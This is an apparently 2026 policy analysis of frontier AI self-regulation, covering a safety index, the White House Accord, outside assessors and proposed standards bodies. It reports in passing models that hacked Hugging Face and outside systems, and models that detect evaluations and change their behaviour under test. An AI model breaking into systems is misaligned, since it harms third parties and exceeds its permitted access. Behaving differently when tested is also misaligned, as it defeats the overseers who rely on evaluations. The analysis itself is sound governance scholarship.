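For the Summer 2026 index, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The final scores are averages of the reviewers' grades. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for two areas. Safety frameworks covers a company's methods for identifying and managing severe risks, and risk assessment covers the tests it has carried out rather than promised.

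| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | D− |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them conditional on what competitors do. These are four of the five companies whose frameworks had become fuller. Developers expanded the material that the new laws required while weakening the pledge that could have hurt their business most. They could do both because a law can require a developer to describe its tests, thresholds and procedures without requiring it to stop.

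The fuller documents still had serious gaps. The reviewers could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without executives' agreement. OpenAI's leaders could overrule its safety advisory group, and xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a release decision.

Companies that scored higher on their frameworks also tended to score higher on testing, which suggests that the documents are not purely symbolic. But the same reviewers graded both areas, so their general opinion of a company may have influenced both grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises developers who publish their weights and let customers add safeguards. The findings about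 what a framework contains depend less on the reviewers' views than the grades do, since anyone can compare the old and new versions.

The grades also show that companies can respond differently to similar pressure. Meta and xAI faced the same American laws, but since the previous edition Meta had risen from sixth to fourth place while xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. Mistral came last although it is based in the EU, which has the strictest rules.

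### The White House Accord

Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after a meeting with technology executives. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

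Duball calls the document that the companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono (2026) uses the same name in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, as does the article's summary. The Joint Commitment and the Accord are almost certainly the same document. Accounts using either name describe a four-part plan, and Duball describes the same meeting and the same six companies. The White House's December statement about the Accord also closely resembles the passage on internal controls that Duball quotes from the Joint Commitment.

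In the one-page document, each company agrees to adopt internal controls, have them checked internally and by an independent external auditor, and set up a board committee to consider the results. The controls should monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and prevent it from breaking into computer systems.

None of this is legally binding. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Duball found no enforcement mechanism. The agreement refers to legislation only once: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). This is hardly a regulatory threat, because it does not make legislation depend on whether the companies keep their word, and codifying steps they have already taken would require little more of them.

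Other signals made legislation look even less likely. According to Duball, Trump continues to oppose federal legislation, and the Speaker of the House described Congress's earlier proposals as obsolete. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Mark Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei, the heads of Meta and Anthropic, both called the agreement a start. But David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were already "accepting responsibility", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

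The administration did create a task force to follow up. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported its launch in early October under the director of national intelligence, who had overseen the auditors' regulator as chair of the SEC. The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*.

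On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

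The dates are an improvement on 2023, when nobody outside the companies could tell when a commitment was overdue. The new commitments also follow part of Wang and colleagues' advice, since they are more precise and cover only a few large companies. They still lack public verification, because none of the dated steps requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the commitments remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies must also hire auditors a month before they need to have any minimum standards for the auditors to check, and each company will write those standards itself.

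### Outside assessors

Two developers had already begun to let outsiders look more closely at their work. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six members of METR's staff had access similar to its own employees'. It compared the six to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

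In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations that study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own conclusions, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask to delay publication.

Letting assessors inside a company is a bigger concession than publishing another document, because they can compare its framework with what its staff do. It also goes beyond what SB 53 requires. But the companies still choose the assessors and can end the arrangement. Proposals for an industry standards body, licensed private regulators or compulsory insurance would take away some of that control.

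The Accord's requirement for external auditors may have encouraged these agreements, but it cannot be the only reason for them. In July, more than two months before the Accord, the Future of Life Institute had already credited Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits. Both companies also needed to restore confidence after a series of security incidents.

### Other explanations for the timing

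Those incidents explain the Accord itself better than any legal threat does. Basu describes it as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. In one, OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, whose site developers use to share models, and lawyers had brought a class action against OpenAI over it. Americans' fears about AI and local opposition to data centres were also putting pressure on politicians. The agreement emphasizes stopping models from breaking into computer systems, which closely matches the incidents. It resembles SB 1047 and the EU code much less, since they cover a wider range of dangers.

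Pressure from staff seems to have achieved little before the incidents became public. On the day of the Accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Employees may still have influenced decisions that outsiders never heard about.

Investors may also influence developers, because companies seeking large sums from them have good reason to show that someone is checking their controls. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, warned in its leaked prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI had said it would delay its share sale until it could make confident decisions about safety.

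Competition gave developers a reason to abandon unilateral pauses, but it can also encourage caution, because a reputation for safety can win business customers. Some restraint also became more attractive as models grew more capable. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws, to selected organisations that could use it to repair their systems. No law required this limit, but releasing the model freely could have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits and public anger.

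The government had power over AI developers even without a new law. In June the Commerce Department, citing national security, used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, and it later restricted an OpenAI model in a similar way. A company that depends on such decisions has reason to sign an agreement the president wants, even if legislation is unlikely. Such pressure does not always favour safety. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic refused over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) describes an administration that generally favours deregulation but was willing to take a regulatory approach to a company that would not remove its safeguards.

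### Documents and conduct

Legal deadlines match the timing of new documents fairly well, but match changes in conduct less closely. Anthropic's clearest use of its framework came in May 2025, before either the EU's duties or SB 53 applied. It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so the framework led it to introduce stricter security and filters to block dangerous answers. Shortly beforehand, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard to exclude some insider threats, which made the new level easier to reach.

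Google had a framework but arguably still fell short of its promises. It had signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments, which included public reporting, before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. It published a short safety document about three weeks after the release and a fuller one later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its word. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and had first released the model as an experiment. The Seoul commitments set no deadline for such reports, so the two sides could disagree about whether Google had broken them even though the case was well documented.

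## What the older cases predict for AI safety frameworks

The cases of solicitors and auditors help predict how AI developers will behave only if the same causes are at work. If a numerical target with a deadline helped to reduce the Law Society's backlog, a similar demand should affect AI developers in a similar way. But the Law Society was already planning reform, so the threat may have contributed less than it seems to have, and the differences between AI and legal complaints may matter more than the similarities. Predictions about AI developers are therefore less certain than the evidence from the older cases.

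### The six conditions in December 2026

| Condition | Older evidence | Does it hold for frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|
| A dated and measurable demand | Solicitors cleared most of their backlog by the deadline | Yes for hiring auditors and publishing documents, no for safety itself |
| An actor able to carry out the threat | Auditors accepted compulsory peer review after the SEC threatened inspections | Yes in Brussels and California, doubtful in Washington |
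| A body able to bind members | Nuclear operators risked losing insurance | No |
| Shared damage from one member's failure | Nuclear operators feared another Three Mile Island | Partly |
| Outsiders who can see real conduct | Shops sold fewer violent games to children once the FTC tested them | Partly, and mainly at two developers |
| A lasting threat | Solicitors relapsed after ministers let the deadline pass | Probably in Europe, uncertain in the United States |

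The White House set deadlines for arrangements rather than results. In January it should be fairly easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but this will reveal little about whether its models are safe. The solicitors' target was a better measure of results, because most closed cases meant that a client had received a decision. A closer equivalent for AI would be a limit on how often a model breaks out of a test environment, with an outsider running the tests.

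The European Commission and California's attorney general can already penalise developers. The threat of federal regulation is harder to judge. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, reports that Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January, which could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. But Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The new Congress can therefore hold hearings more easily than it can pass a law, and hearings put pressure on auditors in the 1980s.

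The administration can act without Congress, as it did when it suspended an Anthropic model. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that officials privately accept that a completely hands-off approach is untenable. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is also considering whether to give the Accord legal force. But the Accord does not specify which failures would lead to a law, so developers cannot tell what they must do to avoid one.

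No existing body can bind AI developers. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the three companies hope to open the authority by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but its enforcement powers are still unclear. Without a law, nothing would oblige Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer to join.

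Trout expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to damage the reputation of the whole industry. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2026. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would regulate frontier developers in general (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Shared damage gives each developer a reason to want the others to be careful, but less reason to be careful itself, because the others bear part of the damage. Reactor owners, unlike AI developers, also had to help pay for each other's accidents.

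METR and the other assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI can see more than any reader of a framework. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that recent models can detect that someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, and that full access to their weights and training logs does not solve this. The FTC's tests of shops worked because the shop assistants did not know which children were testing them. An audit firm that coached its staff before a peer review would at least know it had done so, whereas a developer may not know that its model behaves differently under test.

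How long the American threat lasts depends largely on the state laws. By June 2026 Illinois had also passed a frontier safety bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That month Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that included a three-year pre-emption of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft also contained rules for frontier models, so it would have replaced the threat of state regulation with federal regulation. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

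### Predictions that could fail

The table gives four predictions for 2027. The thresholds are matters of judgement, but setting them in advance makes it harder to reinterpret the results.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| At least five of the Accord's six signatories confirm by 31 January that they have hired an auditor and announced a plan for technical controls, but no more than two publish their auditor's full findings during the year | Two or more fail to confirm these steps, or three or more publish full findings although no law requires it |
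| If Congress or the courts block the state laws, more leading developers loosen a safety commitment in the six months afterwards than in the six months before | The number stays the same or falls |
| No leading developer promises to pause whatever its rivals do, or withholds a finished model from all customers for three months on safety grounds while a rival sells a comparable one | One of them does either |
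| If the Standards Authority opens without government oversight, it publishes no adverse finding about its three founders | It publishes one |

The first prediction is that AI companies will satisfy visible demands first, as self-regulators did in the older cases. Solicitors reduced their backlog but missed the target for quality, and websites posted privacy statements that covered only some of what the FTC wanted. Meeting the December dates would be weak evidence for this prediction, since hiring an auditor is cheap and the president has asked for it. Publishing the findings would be riskier, because they could embarrass a company or help someone suing it. If several companies published them anyway, visible compliance would have led to something more substantial than the older cases suggest.

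Competition also leads developers to loosen their commitments, so testing the second prediction requires comparing their behavior before and after any block on the state laws. Four developers had weakened their pledges to pause by mid-2026, while state and European rules were growing stricter. Developers might also loosen commitments as soon as they expect a court to block the laws, which would make the change after the block look smaller. European rules will hold some commitments in place whatever happens in America, so the clearest evidence would come from promises that only American law covers. If nobody blocks the state laws in 2027, the prediction will remain untested.

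OpenAI may soon provide a test of the third prediction. Stan reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the United Nations Security Council in September 2026 that the company would slow down. The prediction would fail if OpenAI held back a finished model while its rivals carried on, but not if it first waited for an agreement with them. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, but this would not have counted as a failure because the company still supplied the model to selected organisations.

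The last prediction rests on two older cases. Peer reviewers never gave any of the largest audit firms an adverse report in 25 years, and the British newspapers' new body imposed no fines in its first ten years. One year without a published finding would support the prediction only weakly, since a new organisation might not have finished any investigations. A single published finding against Google, OpenAI or Anthropic would be much stronger evidence against it, especially if the finding led the company to delay a release.

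### Differences that weaken or strengthen the threat

AI changes much faster than legal services or auditing did. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that algorithms become around 400% more efficient each year and expects an expensive capability to cost about a tenth as much 12 months later. A rule that covers only a few leading developers when Congress drafts it may therefore cover many small firms by the time it takes effect. It may also miss the most important models. Ball notes that several official definitions of a frontier model did not cover the first reasoning models, which owed much of their ability to a new kind of training.

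Fast change also weakens the incentive to avoid a distant law. In the earlier ten-firm example, joint restraint cost each firm 10 and saved it 40. If the law is two years away and the annual discount factor is 0.9, the saving is worth about 32 today. But a developer that expects the next year or two to decide which companies survive might use a factor of 0.5. The saving is then worth only 10, which just covers the cost of restraint.

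English solicitors had few competitors whom Parliament could not regulate, whereas American AI developers compete with Chinese ones. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported growing support for an American standards body. The same newsletter reported widespread surprise at Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The government can keep a foreign company from selling in the United States, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can copy them and remove the safeguards. American developers can therefore argue that a rule would hold them back without removing the danger, and officials who accept this argument will be less willing to carry out a threat to regulate.

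The American government also wants its AI industry to win. Basu writes that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. On the day of the Accord, Trump promised not to "stifle" the technology. Lord Irvine had no comparable stake in the success of solicitors. The closest older case is the British press, because politicians wanted its support.

Other differences should make a threat more effective. Ball points out that few companies build frontier models, so the state can monitor them without greatly expanding its capacity. Having few firms should also reduce free-riding. Under the figures in the ten-firm example, a firm in an industry of three would restrain itself even if the others did not, but a firm in an industry of six would not. Three firms are planning the Standards Authority, and six signed the Accord.

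Public alarm gives politicians a reason to act, although Smith notes that AI was rarely the main issue in the midterm campaign. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the election, and Smith links the fall to the change in Congress. Like the fall in drug companies' shares in 1993, this is some evidence that the threat of regulation is credible, but investors may have had other worries.

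Some developers have asked for regulation. In June 2026 OpenAI published a plan for federal rules that would codify recent and pending state laws (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In September it backed the FRONTIER Act (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). This support makes a law more likely, but it does not necessarily make the threat of one more effective. A developer that would welcome a law has no reason to improve in order to prevent it, though it may prepare early. The greater chance of a law does put more pressure on companies that oppose regulation. A developer may want a federal law because a single national standard would be easier to meet than several state ones, or because the rules would burden its competitors more.

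### Whether a cycle of scandal and reform is tolerable

American auditing went through several cycles of scandal, threat and reform. Enron's investors and employees suffered badly, but Congress was able to pass a better law afterwards. Some AI failures might leave no chance to improve the rules afterwards. A model might help someone release an engineered virus, for example, or developers might lose control of a system that could copy itself.

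Developing rules through repeated crises can work well for ordinary failures, but it may be unacceptable when a few failures could cause permanent harm. If each crisis had a 5% chance of causing such harm, and it took four crises to produce adequate rules, the total risk would be about 19%. These numbers are illustrative, and experts disagree widely about the real ones.

The cycle would be easier to tolerate if small failures reliably came before large ones and people learned the right lessons from them. The break-ins of 2026 were somewhat encouraging, since they did limited damage and helped to produce the Accord. But the Accord and Subramanyam's proposal both focused on the kind of failure that had just occurred. Credit rating agencies likewise improved their company ratings after Enron, then failed on mortgage securities. Small failures will also provide less warning if models behave well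 whenever they detect a test.

The threat of regulation is a reasonable way to deal with late safety reports and most security failures, because officials can legislate if the threat fails. It is poorly suited to preventing irreversible harm, since safeguards have to work before the first failure. Early rules also have risks. Wu's warning that a premature rule can lock in a bad guess applies strongly to AI, and a badly designed test could give false confidence. But these risks are a better argument for rules that an agency can revise quickly than for waiting until something goes wrong.

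### An industry standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers under the SEC's supervision. Developers would at first voluntarily share their models with the new body for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would develop some tests that developers could not see in advance, and it could coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis wanted it running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

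Under this plan, the body could eventually bind its members and would test their models directly, which would supply two of the missing conditions. The version that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing would have no government oversight. Stan reports that the companies had wanted oversight, but that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The lack of oversight is a serious weakness, because a self-regulator in DeMarzo and colleagues' model investigates much less when no government oversees it, and the nuclear operators' own body had a public regulator behind it.

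Antitrust law is another obstacle. Ball warns that developers could break it just by sharing safety information directly with each other, and an agreement to slow down would be even riskier. In 1993 the Department of Justice refused to let drug companies coordinate even though they proposed to hold prices down. A slowdown would probably need the government's approval, so developers cannot entirely avoid politics by setting up a private body.

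Elon Musk has suggested that leading American and Chinese developers test each other's models, according to Rubio-Licht. This is similar to the auditors' peer review. Rivals might be fairly strict, since audit firms were more lenient when reviewing firms they did not compete with. But developers might also hold back criticism of a company that would soon be testing their own models.

### Licensed private regulators and insurers

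Ball would have the government license several private regulators and let developers choose whether to join one. A developer that met its regulator's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Ball argues that a central agency would adapt too slowly, while competing regulators could try different methods. But developers might choose the most lenient regulator, just as audit firms could improve their chances by hiring a reviewer from a distant city. Ball's plan includes safeguards against this, but they would presumably depend on the government's willingness to revoke a regulator's license.

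The scheme is attractive because its legal protection gives developers a reason to accept inspection even when Congress is unlikely to act, which threats of regulation cannot do. Its main drawback is that the same protection would remove some of the pressure from lawsuits, which also doesn't depend on politicians acting. The protection would not cover a developer whose model broke into another company's systems on its own, because no customer would have misused the model.

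An insurer could act as a similar private inspector, because it must pay for accidents and so has reason to check its clients, charge careless ones more and refuse the worst. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company that did not fund the research, argues that the market is unlikely to produce this result by itself. Insurers competing for business may charge too little or accept superficial checks, and insured clients have less reason to be careful. Trout proposes that the law require developers to carry insurance only for catastrophic risks, preferably from one specialised insurer that they own jointly. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer it owned alone.

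Such an insurer would resemble the arrangements that helped to discipline nuclear operators. It would give developers a financial interest in each other's safety and the power to make a careless member pay more. But an insurer cannot pay out more than it has, and losses from the worst AI risks would exceed that. It therefore has little financial reason to distinguish between a disaster that would bankrupt it and one a hundred times worse.

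### Statutory oversight and staying voluntary

Tom Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, stresses the need to ensure that developers' decisions serve the public interest. Outside testing alone may not achieve this. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other measures, such as a requirement that companies fix the faults testers find. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late unless developers keep records as they work and truly independent people verify them.

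LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and a referral to House committee on 23 July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The commerce secretary could also impose emergency restrictions when a catastrophe seemed imminent. A year-long violation could cost $365 million, about 1% of the $30 billion that OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise in September. The emergency power would probably worry a developer more than the fine.

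The bill would also require Congress's audit office to report every year on whether the organisations that verify developers' safety are independent of the industry. The Public Oversight Board did some of this for auditors' peer review until the profession stopped cooperating. But the recent changes at the PCAOB show that a statute does not guarantee steady oversight.

The case for staying voluntary is strongest while the tests are still unreliable. Making today's tests compulsory by law could encourage developers to train models to pass them. Anthropic and OpenAI have admitted assessors without being legally required to, and penalties for breaking promises may discourage developers from making any. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued at the signing of the Accord that "safety is how trust is earned". This is plausible where a failure would hurt the customer, but less so where strangers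 would bear most of the harm.

Hassabis accepts part of this case, since his proposal starts with voluntary testing and makes the tests compulsory once they work. But it sets no date for the change, and the solicitors' experience suggests setting one and keeping to it. Someone outside the industry should also judge whether the tests are good enough, because otherwise developers would have a say in when their own obligations begin.
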